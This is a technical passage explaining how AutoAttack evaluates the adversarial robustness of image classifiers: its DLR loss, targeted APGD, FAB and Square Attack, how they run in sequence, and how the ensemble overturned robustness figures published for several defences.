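A better step size can't help when the gradient is zero, which happens with the cross-entropy loss when a network is very confident. The CW loss avoids this problem, but its value still grows with the logits.

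One way to remove the scale is to divide the CW loss by another difference between logits. The gap between the highest and second-highest logits won't do. As long as the network classifies the picture correctly, that gap is the same as the one in the CW loss, so the ratio would always be −1 and its gradient zero. Croce and Hein use the gap between the highest and third-highest logits instead. With z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) for the logits in descending order, the DLR loss is

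DLR(x, y) = − ( z_y − largest z_i among the classes i ≠ y ) / ( z_(1) − z_(3) )

To see that neither shifting nor rescaling the logits changes it, replace every logit z_i by a·z_i + b, where a is positive. The order of the classes stays the same. Any difference between two logits becomes

(a·z_i + b) − (a·z_j + b) = a · (z_i − z_j)

The shift b disappears, and the factor a cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The loss is unchanged for every possible picture, so its gradient is unchanged too.

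The logits (10, 8, 2), with the first class correct, show the difference between the three losses. These are their values before and after multiplying the logits by 100, in single precision:

| Loss | Logits (10, 8, 2) | Logits (1000, 800, 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.13 | 0 |
| CW | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −2/8 = −0.25 | −200/800 = −0.25 |

DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the input correctly and becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest score. If the attack continues after that, it lowers the correct class's score further relative to the others.

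*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) presents DLR as the remedy for severe failures of the CW loss on models with exceptionally large logits. But scale alone is unlikely to cause such failures. Like PGD, APGD with the CW loss would take the same steps if the logits were rescaled, because its two conditions only check whether the loss went up. This would not hold if the logits were too large for the computer to store.

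The denominator also changes the direction of the attack, and this may matter more. While the network is right, the DLR gradient has the same signs as

∇z_(2) − (1 − r) · ∇z_y − r · ∇z_(3), where r = (z_y − z_(2)) / (z_y − z_(3))

The CW gradient is ∇z_(2) − ∇z_y. Both gradients push up the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class, but DLR's moves a share r of the downward push from the correct class to the class with the third-highest logit. In the example, r is 0.25. Lowering the third-highest logit increases the DLR loss without bringing the network closer to an error. If the logits go from (10, 8, 2) to (10, 8, −6), the DLR loss rises from −0.25 to −0.125, while the CW loss stays at −2.

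This seems to make DLR slightly weaker on ordinary robust models. On the ten most robust of the 25 CIFAR-10 models with ε = 8/255 in Croce and Hein's comparison, APGD did 0.2 to 0.9 points better with the CW loss than with DLR. When the wrong classes are nearly tied, however, r is close to 1, and maximizing DLR mostly widens the gap between the two highest-scoring wrong classes. That may keep the attack from switching back and forth between them.

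DLR is a safer choice of loss than CW. When Croce and Hein took the best result for each loss over all the PGD variants and APGD, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. DLR's lead in the average is less informative, because it comes entirely from the two networks by Wang and Zhang.

### Aiming at one class at a time

CW and untargeted DLR both raise whichever wrong class has the highest score at the moment, and this may be a class that the attack can never push into first place. Gowal and colleagues explain the problem with a picture that consists of a single number and a linear classifier with three classes. To put figures on their example, suppose the attacker may change the number by any d from −8 to 8, and the lead of each wrong class over the correct one is

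class 1: −3 + d/4

class 2: −3 − d/2

Class 1 never overtakes the correct class and still trails it by 1 at d = 8. Class 2 does overtake it, and leads by 1 at d = −8. Class 1 is ahead of class 2 when d is positive, so an attack on the CW loss that starts there moves to d = 8 and fails. The attack succeeds only if it starts at a negative d. It therefore works half the time with one random start and 75% of the time with two, while a run aimed at class 2 always succeeds.

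More generally, if a classifier is linear within the allowed region, each wrong class's lead over the correct class is linear too, so gradient ascent on that lead reaches its maximum. The CW loss takes the largest of these leads at each point, which can create separate peaks of different heights. Gowal and colleagues prove that on a locally linear model with C classes, C − 1 runs, one aimed at each wrong class, always find an optimal attack.

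One test of how often this matters used a million random linear classifiers with three classes. PGD with the CW loss and two random starts found an adversarial example 96.16% of the time when one existed. The figure fell to 92.39% when the attack could reach only one of the two wrong classes. Robust models tend to have few classes that an attack can reach, so the problem should be worse on them than on less robust models.

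For a chosen target class t, AutoAttack uses

Targeted DLR(x, y, t) = − ( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2 )

If the target is the third-highest class and the denominator is z_(1) − z_(3), the ratio is −1 however much the target's score improves. The new denominator avoids this by replacing z_(3) with the average of the third and fourth logits. With logits (10, 8, 2, 0) and the third class as the target, the loss is −8/9, or about −0.89. Raising the target's logit from 2 to 4 changes the loss to −6/8 = −0.75, so the attack has a gradient to follow. Shifting or rescaling the logits still doesn't change the loss.

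The targeted formula needs at least four classes, and the untargeted one needs at least three, so neither works on a malware detector with two outputs, "harmful" and "harmless". Someone testing that detector has to replace the loss or leave this attack out, and leaving it out weakens the evaluation.

AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered picture. On CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class. ImageNet, a much larger dataset of photographs, usually has 1,000 classes, and 999 runs per picture would be far too slow. Nine is probably more than enough in most cases. When Gowal and colleagues targeted only the top two classes, they already did better than untargeted PGD with the same amount of computation on three of four CIFAR-10 models and all three ImageNet models.

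APGD with cross-entropy remains untargeted and runs once. Croce and Hein kept this loss partly because many researchers use it and partly because it did best against defences with a random component. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class even after the first error, so a randomised network is more likely to misclassify the image again on its next random draw.

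Targeted DLR lowered accuracy more than untargeted DLR in 35 of the 36 cases outside MNIST where Croce and Hein compared the two. The exception was the k-winners-take-all network, whose output jumps so much that gradients are of little use. The comparison somewhat favors the targeted attack, which had nine runs totaling 900 steps, while the untargeted attack had five runs totaling 500.

Two other experiments indicate that the extra steps aren't the reason. Gowal and colleagues gave untargeted PGD and their targeted attack, MultiTargeted, the same 180,000 steps per picture. The TRADES network's accuracy was 53.70% under PGD and 53.07% under MultiTargeted. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the figures were 44.51% and 44.05%.

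The gap was much larger on a model that Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues trained with additional unlabelled images in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). Its accuracy was 61.10% under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. Untargeted PGD with 1,000 random starts of 100 steps each did slightly worse than with 20 starts of 200 steps. More restarts don't help if nearly every start leads the attack towards the wrong class.

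Targeting can also change how two models compare. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks by Xie and colleagues, one of which had extra blocks for removing noise. The one with the extra blocks looked more robust under untargeted PGD, but the two looked about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

On MNIST, by contrast, targeting weakened APGD on six of the nine models that Croce and Hein tested and helped on only two. Gowal and colleagues saw the same on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, where untargeted PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21% and MultiTargeted only to 88.43%. They attribute this to the network's nonlinearity. By comparing gradients at many nearby points, they found that the CIFAR-10 models behaved almost linearly around test images, while this MNIST network did not. Without that near-linearity, even a run aimed at the right class can get stuck, and it's better to spend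 the budget on more starting points. Square Attack, another component of AutoAttack, makes up for this weakness on MNIST.

### Does step size, loss or targeting matter most?

Across all 43 models, replacing PGD with APGD lowers average accuracy by one or two points, and replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowers it by 5.5. The larger drop from DLR comes entirely from ten models. On the other 33, DLR was slightly worse than cross-entropy on average. A single network by Pang and colleagues contributes two of the 5.5 points, since its accuracy is 85.58% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR.

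Medians give a better idea of a typical model. Croce and Hein list results for all the relevant attacks on 24 CIFAR-10 models with ε = 8/255. Changing one part of the attack at a time lowered robust accuracy on these models by the following number of percentage points:

| Change | Median reduction | Largest reduction | Models with a reduction above 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 to APGD, both with DLR | 0.3 | 12.9 | 5 |
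| From cross-entropy to DLR, both with APGD | 0.2 | 85.1 | 7 |
| From untargeted to targeted DLR, both with APGD | 2.8 | 12.5 | 7 |

For a typical model in this group, targeting mattered about ten times as much as either of the other changes. Changing the loss weakened the attack on 11 of the 24 models, but it also produced by far the largest single correction. A second loss is therefore essential for exposing falsely robust models, while targeting matters most for ranking sound models that are a few points apart.

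APGD's step-size rule affects the final accuracy least, but it probably saves a lot of computation. Targeted APGD left the TRADES network with 53.10% accuracy after 900 steps per image, and Gowal and colleagues reached almost the same accuracy with 180,000. They found that additional steps and restarts eventually stop helping, so they may have needed far fewer than 180,000.

Newer models give a somewhat different picture. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, attacked recent robust networks with 100-step runs of APGD, changing only the loss. These are the accuracies for one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, with ε = 8/255:

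| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR | Their new untargeted variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.29% | 67.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 38.81% | 38.94% |
| SVHN (house numbers, 10 classes) | 68.27% | 66.21% | 64.02% | 64.72% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.28% | 31.40% |

Here, changing the loss lowered accuracy by two to five points, and targeting lowered it by another one or two. The loss mattered most on the datasets with 100 and 200 classes. Cross-entropy spreads its push over all the wrong classes, so having more of them probably leaves less push toward the one the attack could reach.

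In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured the combined effect of the loss and targeting by switching parts of AutoAttack on and off. On three sound CIFAR-10 models, adding targeted APGD to APGD with cross-entropy raised the share of misclassified pictures from 28.6% to 32.2%, from 38.8% to 41.4% and from 40.3% to 41.8%. Starting from a random point instead of the original picture changed the combined result by at most 0.1 percentage points.

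Those gains require much more running time. On the first of the three models, the time for 1,000 pictures rose from 74 to 556 seconds. Al-Najjar and Jelasity designed a new variant to avoid this increase. It computes the first gradient with cross-entropy, spends the next few steps pushing each picture away from its tenth-ranked class, and then continues with ordinary untargeted DLR. On the CIFAR-10 network, it came within 0.15 points of targeted APGD in 275 seconds instead of 1,938. If one run with a better start can nearly match nine targeted runs, much of the benefit of targeting on these models may come from starting in the right direction.

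## What do the other two attacks in AutoAttack add?

Both APGD attacks use the gradient of a loss to increase it, so both can fail on a network with useless gradients. Croce and Hein therefore added two existing attacks that search in other ways. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) moves towards the nearest point where the label changes. Square Attack recolours random patches of the picture without computing a gradient.

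### FAB: the smallest change that works

FAB is a minimum-norm attack, like the original CW attack, so it looks for the smallest change that causes an error. To find it, FAB uses the decision boundary, the surface on which a wrong class i has the same score as the correct class y. The boundary is curved, but near the current point x it's close to a flat plane:

(z_i − z_y) + (∇z_i − ∇z_y) · (x′ − x) = 0

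The logits and gradients are those at x, and x′ is any point on the plane. Under the l∞ norm, the distance from x to the plane is

|z_i − z_y| / (sum of the absolute entries of ∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Suppose a picture has only two colour values. A wrong class's logit is 0.4 below the correct one's, and the gap shrinks by 3 for every unit added to one value and by 1 for every unit added to the other. The distance is 0.4 / (3 + 1) = 0.1, and adding 0.1 to both values closes the gap, since 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the gap and the gradients 100 times larger, so the distance is still 0.1. The method also has no step size to tune.

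*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes each iteration as follows:

1. FAB computes the plane for each wrong class and picks the nearest one.
2. It finds the point on that plane closest to the current picture, and also the point closest to the original picture, keeping all colour values valid.
3. It moves to a weighted average of these two points, overshooting the plane by 5%. The original picture's point gets at most 10% of the weight.
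4. If the network mislabels the new picture, FAB saves it if it is the closest error so far, then goes back a tenth of the way towards the original.

In the example, the search starts at the original picture, so the two points in step 2 are the same. FAB changes both values by 0.105, which gives the wrong class a lead of 0.02. It saves this picture, goes back to a change of 0.0945 and computes the plane again from there. On a curved boundary, going back repeatedly lets the search move along the boundary towards the original picture. A final interpolation removes the overshoot. The wrong class's lead is −0.4 at the original and 0.02 at a change of 0.105, so a straight line between them crosses zero at exactly 0.1.

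An older attack, DeepFool, uses the same flat approximation but stops at the first misclassified picture it finds, which may be far from the original.

Rescaling the logits doesn't affect FAB, which helps it on the network by Pang and colleagues that APGD with cross-entropy failed to break. PGD with cross-entropy left it with 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the logits by a million and choosing a better step size lowered that to 2.5%. FAB lowered it to 0.3% with its usual settings and the original logits.

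FAB returns a distance for each picture, so one run gives robust accuracy at every ε. AutoAttack doesn't use this, because it only checks whether the change is within one chosen ε. It also aims each FAB run at a single wrong class. Ordinary FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation on ImageNet, while the targeted version needs only the gradient of z_t − z_y for its target t. AutoAttack runs the targeted version for 100 steps on each of the same nine classes as targeted APGD, and counts any wrong label as a success.

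### Square Attack: random patches

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. The attack makes a random change to the image, keeps it if the loss improves and otherwise undoes it. It needs only the class scores, from which it computes the CW loss.

The attack begins by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly raises or lowers each colour channel by ε. Each query then tries changing one square at a random position. For each colour channel, the attack picks up or down at random and moves all the values in the square to that end of their allowed range. With ε = 8, a red value that was originally 120 is therefore always 112 or 128. The search ends as soon as the network gives a wrong label.

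The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as APGD shortens its steps. AutoAttack starts with squares that cover 80% of the picture and halves their area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 picture, their sides shrink from 29 pixels to 4. The schedule was made for 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops at 5,000 and never reaches the smallest squares.

Squares work well because most image classifiers begin with small square filters that slide across the picture. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers its whole window. A 6 × 6 patch contains 16 complete windows of a 3 × 3 filter, while a 3 × 12 patch with the same area contains only 10. On an undefended ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, but 339 when Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels instead. The stripes alone can be enough, because the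 median number of queries on another undefended network was one.

Masked gradients can't mislead an attack that doesn't use any. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on MNIST networks trained with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that restrict the size of the logits or the differences between them:

| Attack | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 62.4% | 70.6% |
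| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Square Attack, one run | 6.1% | 2.6% |

One run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries, did about as well as 10,000 runs of PGD.

Square Attack is much weaker than the white-box attacks on networks with good gradients. It left Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with 53.10% accuracy, compared with 44.28% under targeted APGD. Its 5,000 queries aren't always enough on models that mask their gradients, either. Croce and Hein measured 20.44% accuracy on a k-winners-take-all network, but with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures.

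### Running the four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack first removes the pictures that the network already gets wrong. It then runs APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD with the DLR loss, targeted FAB and Square Attack, in that order. Each attack runs only on the pictures that all earlier attacks failed on, and it starts from the unaltered versions.

Take ten test pictures, of which the network mislabels picture 1 without any attack. The table gives the pictures that each attack could fool if it ran alone, and what happens when they run in sequence:

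| Attack | Could fool alone | Receives | Newly fooled | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 2, 3, 4 | 2–10 | 2, 3, 4 | 6 |
| Targeted APGD | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 5–10 | 5, 6 | 4 |
| Targeted FAB | 2, 3, 5 | 7–10 | none | 4 |
| Square Attack | 2, 7 | 7–10 | 7 | 3 |

Robust accuracy is 30%, because all four attacks fail on three of the ten pictures. Alone, the attacks would have given 60%, 50%, 60% and 70%. AutoAttack counts a picture as robust only if every attack fails on it, so its result can be well below that of the best single attack. Square Attack is the weakest of the four, but it succeeds on one picture where the others all fail. FAB adds no pictures here, but only because it runs late. If it ran before targeted APGD, picture 5 would count as its success.

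The sequence saves time on fragile models, since most pictures drop out early. If every forward or backward pass counts as one query, APGD needs two queries per step and FAB three. A picture that survives to the end then takes about 200 + 1,800 + 2,700 + 5,000 = 9,700 queries, just over half of them from Square Attack.

Targeted versions of APGD and FAB replaced the untargeted ones in the sequence in August 2020, after the first release, according to the documentation of the code, Croce and Hein's *AutoAttack* (2020). AutoAttack+, a version that needs more computation, runs both kinds, with five restarts for the untargeted attacks.

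### Models with a random component

Against randomised defences, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each APGD step, so each step takes 20 times as much computation. They run APGD once with the untargeted version of each of the two losses.

For randomized defenses, AutoAttack omits FAB because FAB stops just past the decision boundary, where the next random draw may well restore the correct label. Even on a network by Grathwohl and colleagues whose randomness had little influence, FAB reduced accuracy only to 66.48%, while APGD with cross-entropy reduced it to 7.19%.

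In their experiments, Croce and Hein kept Square Attack but made it accept a patch only if the loss improved on average over 20 passes. They cut it to 1,000 iterations to limit computation. This version had little effect. A randomised ensemble by Wang and colleagues had 82.39% accuracy on unaltered pictures, 78.61% under Square Attack and 48.81% under APGD with cross-entropy. The randomised version in the released code also leaves out Square Attack and runs only the two APGD attacks.

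The final score also has to allow for chance, so for each picture Croce and Hein classify every attack's result five times and keep the result that the network mislabels most often. On Wang and colleagues' ensemble, this gave an average accuracy of 45.56%, about three points below the accuracy under the best single attack.

### Which attacks do the work?

Croce and Hein ran each attack separately on 49 models without a random component. Their results show how often each attack was the strongest, counting ties, and how far behind the strongest it fell on its worst model:

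| Attack | Models on which it was strongest | Largest gap to the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 0 | 89.5 points |
| Targeted APGD | 35 | 11.9 points |
| Targeted FAB | 6 | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | 10 | 88.5 points |

Square Attack was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models. Outside MNIST, it was strongest only on the k-winners-take-all network, where FAB found no adversarial examples. FAB's failure is unsurprising because it relies on linear approximations, which work poorly for discontinuous functions.

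Combining the attacks lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points compared with the strongest single attack on the same model. But a tester doesn't know in advance which attack will be strongest, and choosing the wrong one can overstate accuracy by far more than that. The ensemble is mainly useful because the other attacks can compensate when one fails badly.

The value of that insurance depends on the model. Melis and colleagues added the attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with ε = 8/255. They used three adversarially trained networks (a WideResNet, a smaller ResNet and a vision transformer) and a k-winners-take-all network, whose gradients are obfuscated. Each cell gives the share of pictures that the network got wrong and the average number of queries per picture:

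| Attacks run | WideResNet | Smaller ResNet | Transformer | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6%, 196 | 38.8%, 186 | 40.3%, 195 | 64.3%, 142 |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2%, 1,440 | 41.4%, 1,260 | 41.8%, 1,262 | 75.6%, 629 |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2%, 3,290 | 41.4%, 2,859 | 41.9%, 2,848 | 75.6%, 1,267 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2%, 6,683 | 41.4%, 5,792 | 41.9%, 5,755 | 86.5%, 1,818 |

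Adding FAB and Square Attack produced one more misclassified picture across the three adversarially trained networks, on the transformer. The two attacks accounted for more than three quarters of the queries and raised the transformer's running time from 23 minutes to 101. Under the l2 norm, neither attack raised the error rate of any of the three networks.

The query counts depend on how many pictures the earlier attacks fail to fool. On the WideResNet, 678 of the 1,000 pictures reached Square Attack and each used all 5,000 queries, an average of 3,390 per picture over the whole set. AutoAttack therefore uses most of its computation on pictures it can't fool, and a more robust model takes longer to test.

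A test on 1,000 pictures can't detect very small contributions, but Croce and Hein's results on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures agree with it. On the ten most robust models they tested at this ε, the full ensemble lowered accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.24 points more than targeted APGD alone. FAB by itself came within 0.6 points of targeted APGD on all ten, but it adds little to the ensemble because it tends to fool the same pictures.

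Square Attack raised the error rate on the k-winners-take-all network from 75.6% to 86.5%. FAB again added nothing there. Averaging gradients had little effect on any of the four networks, but none of them has a random component, so this is not evidence against averaging for random defences.

Melis and colleagues advise testers to run only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and to keep the whole ensemble for models they suspect of obfuscated gradients. But people often use AutoAttack to find out whether a model has obfuscated gradients. One compromise would be to run Square Attack on a random hundred of the surviving pictures. On the k-winners-take-all network it fooled 109 of 244 pictures, or 45%, so a hundred would be plenty to expose the problem. On the WideResNet it fooled none of 678, and the sample would reduce the queries per test picture from 3,390 to about 500.

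### Automatic ensembles and better components

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by judgement. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) presents AutoAE, an algorithm that chooses the attacks instead. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the most additional pictures per step.

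Suppose attack A fools 40 of 100 pictures in 100 steps and attack B fools 60 in 300 steps. AutoAE picks A first because it fools 0.4 pictures per step, compared with 0.2 for B. If B would then fool only 30 pictures that A missed, its rate falls to 0.1, so AutoAE next picks an attack C that fools 15 new pictures in 100 steps, a rate of 0.15. Because an attack can't fool more new pictures as the ensemble grows, Liu and colleagues could prove that this greedy method reaches at least 63% of the best possible success rate for the same number of steps. The guarantee covers only the model and pictures used to build the ensemble.

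AutoAE's ensemble for l∞ attacks was built on a single CIFAR-10 network that ranked 49th on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. It was capped at 1,000 steps, compared with AutoAttack's 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries. The ensemble was then applied unchanged to stronger defences, as was a second ensemble for l2 attacks. On 29 of the 45 defences tested, AutoAE gave a lower accuracy than any previously known attack.

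Most of AutoAE's improvements over AutoAttack are tiny. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models tested under l∞, the median difference is about 0.05 points, or five or six pictures in 10,000. The gains on five ImageNet models are larger, at 0.2 to 1.4 points. AutoAE is best seen as a way to get almost the same score on sound models with less computation. Its candidate attacks all use gradients, so its ensembles have no equivalent of Square Attack, and the comparison with leading defences doesn't test how the ensembles would handle masked gradients.

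Liu and colleagues built an ensemble specifically for the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model and report 46.3% accuracy under it, compared with 66.53% under their general ensemble. Both ensembles draw on the same candidate attacks, and AutoAttack, which runs versions of three of those attacks, leaves accuracy at 66.58%. It is hard to see how a different mix of the same attacks could remove another 20 points, so the 46.3% figure needs replication.

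Another route to a better ensemble is to find stronger components. *AttackBench* compares 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under a common limit on queries. It plots the accuracy that each attack leaves against ε and measures the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. The reference is the curve obtained by taking the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found for each picture. An attack's score is

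optimality = (A · ε₀ − area for this attack) / (A · ε₀ − area for the reference)

Here A is the accuracy on unaltered pictures and ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the reference leaves no correct answers. If A = 0.9, ε₀ = 0.1, and the areas are 0.036 for the attack and 0.030 for the reference, the score is 0.054 / 0.060, or 90%. An attack that matched the reference on every picture would score 100%. The reference is only the best result so far, so a new attack can lower the other attacks' scores.

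*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a benchmark in which APGD is among the few attacks that do consistently well on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The others are σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD, and PDPGD needs less computation than APGD. The results also depend on the software. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A tester who runs APGD from the wrong library could lose far more than they would gain by adding FAB and Square Attack on a sound model.

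*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines the two ideas by building ensembles of minimum-norm attacks for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, and testing them on models that were not used to build them. These budgets are in the same range as the 9,700 queries AutoAttack uses on an image that none of its attacks fool.

These alternatives haven't displaced AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs all four attacks on 1,024 pictures per model and attributes AutoAttack's popularity partly to their fixed settings and diversity. Other papers use a reduced version to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, which it describes as much less effective, cuts the attacks from 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the CIFAR test pictures. The ablation supports leaving out FAB, but the paper acknowledges that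 shorter attacks let some borderline pictures survive. Its scores can be compared with one another, but they may be slightly higher than those from the full AutoAttack.

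## What did AutoAttack find in published defences?

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to recheck other researchers' published robustness figures. They gathered models from 35 papers, mostly from recent machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, and ran the attacks with fixed settings. Forty-nine of the models were deterministic, meaning they always give the same picture the same label. Of these, 43 were trained to withstand l∞ attacks and six to withstand l2 attacks. They ran nine more tests on models with a random component.

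AutoAttack found lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models. The median drop was 3.9 points, but 13 models lost more than 10 points and eight lost more than 30. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network by Qin and colleagues, which scored 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper. They had tested it with a variant of PGD that used 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

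### Small corrections to adversarially trained models

Most of the strongest CIFAR-10 models in the study used a form of adversarial training, and they typically lost only a few points of robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network went from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the TRADES network from 56.43% to 53.08%. A network that Carmon and colleagues trained with extra unlabelled pictures went from 62.5% to 59.53%. All three lost about three points, so their ranking didn't change.

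Even these corrections depend on which published figure is the baseline. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper gives 45.8% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD, which would make the correction less than two percentage points.

The ranking as a whole changed much more. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, the top five by published accuracy had scores from 58.6% to 68.7%. Under AutoAttack, four of those five did worse than Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained with the standard method and rose from 17th place to 10th.

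### Bilateral adversarial training: a large loss despite careful tests

Two of those four models came from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018), which alters both the picture and its label during training. A single attack step pushes each picture towards the most plausible wrong class. The method also moves part of the label's weight from the correct class to the wrong ones, giving the most plausible wrong class the smallest share. Ordinary label smoothing gives every wrong class an equal share.

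The better-scoring of the two networks fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, although Wang and Zhang had tested their method more thoroughly than most. They ran up to 1,000 steps of PGD with both cross-entropy and the CW loss. They also tried adversarial examples computed on other networks. These worked less well than white-box attacks, so they concluded that their models didn't suffer from gradient masking. These are the accuracies under increasingly effective attacks:

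| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang: PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | 66.9% |
| Wang and Zhang: PGD, 1,000 steps, cross-entropy | 61.4% |
| Wang and Zhang: PGD, 1,000 steps, CW loss | 59.3% |
| Croce and Hein: PGD, 100 steps of 2ε, CW loss | 56.71% |
| Croce and Hein: PGD, 100 steps of 2ε, DLR loss | 35.15% |
| Targeted APGD | 29.73% |
| AutoAttack | 26.93% |

The 66.9% is an average over three networks under a fairly short attack. AutoAttack's result is 40 points below that average, but only 32 points below the 59.3% that Wang and Zhang found with their strongest attack. PGD and CW still failed, because neither longer runs nor the CW loss came close to the AutoAttack result. Replacing the CW loss with DLR at the same step size made the biggest difference, nearly 22 points. The altered labels may be the reason, since they probably bring the wrong classes' scores close together,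 as label smoothing does.

Wang and Zhang wanted the network's gradients to be small because they expected an attack on a flat loss surface to fail, however many steps it took. But gradient masking would also make such an attack fail, and one of their own results was a possible sign of it. At ε = 8, networks trained on attacks with a limit of 4 scored about nine points higher than networks trained with the full limit of 8. It would be strange if training against a weaker attack gave so much more protection against a stronger one.

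### Defences that collapsed

Under AutoAttack, six of the 49 models had an accuracy of about 1% or less, although their published figures ranged from 15.5% to 64.25%. The largest drop was for an MNIST defence from *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations* (Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues, 2019). The defence passes the network's internal features through bell-shaped functions meant to move the classes further apart. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy at ε = 0.3 from the published 64.25% to zero.

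The 64.25% came from only 10 steps of an attack similar to PGD with momentum. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also ran PGD for 40 steps, but with ε = 0.1, a third of the limit. They list 98.79% accuracy under "C&W", meaning the original l2 attack, which they ran for 50 iterations, far fewer than its inventors had allowed. Croce and Hein ran PGD with the CW loss, which also goes by that name, and accuracy was 0% at every step size they tried.

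Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues had checked their defence for masked gradients and found no sign of them. Single-step attacks did no better than longer ones, larger changes caused more errors, and accuracy was still 70.92% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack. But Square Attack, which is also gradient-free, lowered accuracy to 0% by itself. Testing with a gradient-free attack can therefore miss a defence's weakness if the attack isn't strong enough.

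*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) also tried to separate the classes inside the network. Its published robust accuracy of 32.32% on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.28% under AutoAttack. Mustafa and colleagues had run PGD for only 10 steps of ε/10, so an attack that started at one edge of the allowed range couldn't get past the middle. A longer run with larger steps would have exposed most of the problem.

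An ensemble of three networks by Pang and colleagues had the same problem. They trained the networks to disagree about the wrong classes, hoping that no single adversarial example would fool all three. Tramèr and colleagues independently retested it with ordinary PGD at ε = 0.01, starting from the original code, which ran 10 steps of size ε/10. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times per picture reduced it to 7%. At ε = 0.02, AutoAttack reduced accuracy from the published 30.4% to 0%.

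The accuracy of a later defence by Pang and colleagues fell from 31.4% to 0% for a different reason. The defence trains a network to place each picture's features near a fixed centre for its class, and uses the distances to the centres as logits. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200, a gap at which cross-entropy has no usable gradient. They attacked the distances directly, one class at a time, and reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. They left open whether PGD with the CW loss would also work. Croce and Hein's results suggest that it does, since their best run with this loss reduced accuracy to 0.47%.

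### Models with a random component

AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the published one in all nine tests of randomised models, and the difference exceeded 10 points in seven. The largest was for JEM, a network by Grathwohl and colleagues that can both classify pictures and generate them. Before classifying a picture, it can first adjust it with a few random steps towards pictures that it assigns a higher probability. These are the accuracies at ε = 8/255:

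| Random steps before classifying | Published | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |

Ten random steps added 28 points of robust accuracy according to the published figures, but fewer than four under AutoAttack. Even the smaller gain may be overstated, because Croce and Hein computed the adversarial examples on the version without random steps and reused them on the other two. The published figures are also estimates, which Croce and Hein extrapolated from tables in a newer version of the paper because Grathwohl and colleagues had plotted their results as curves.

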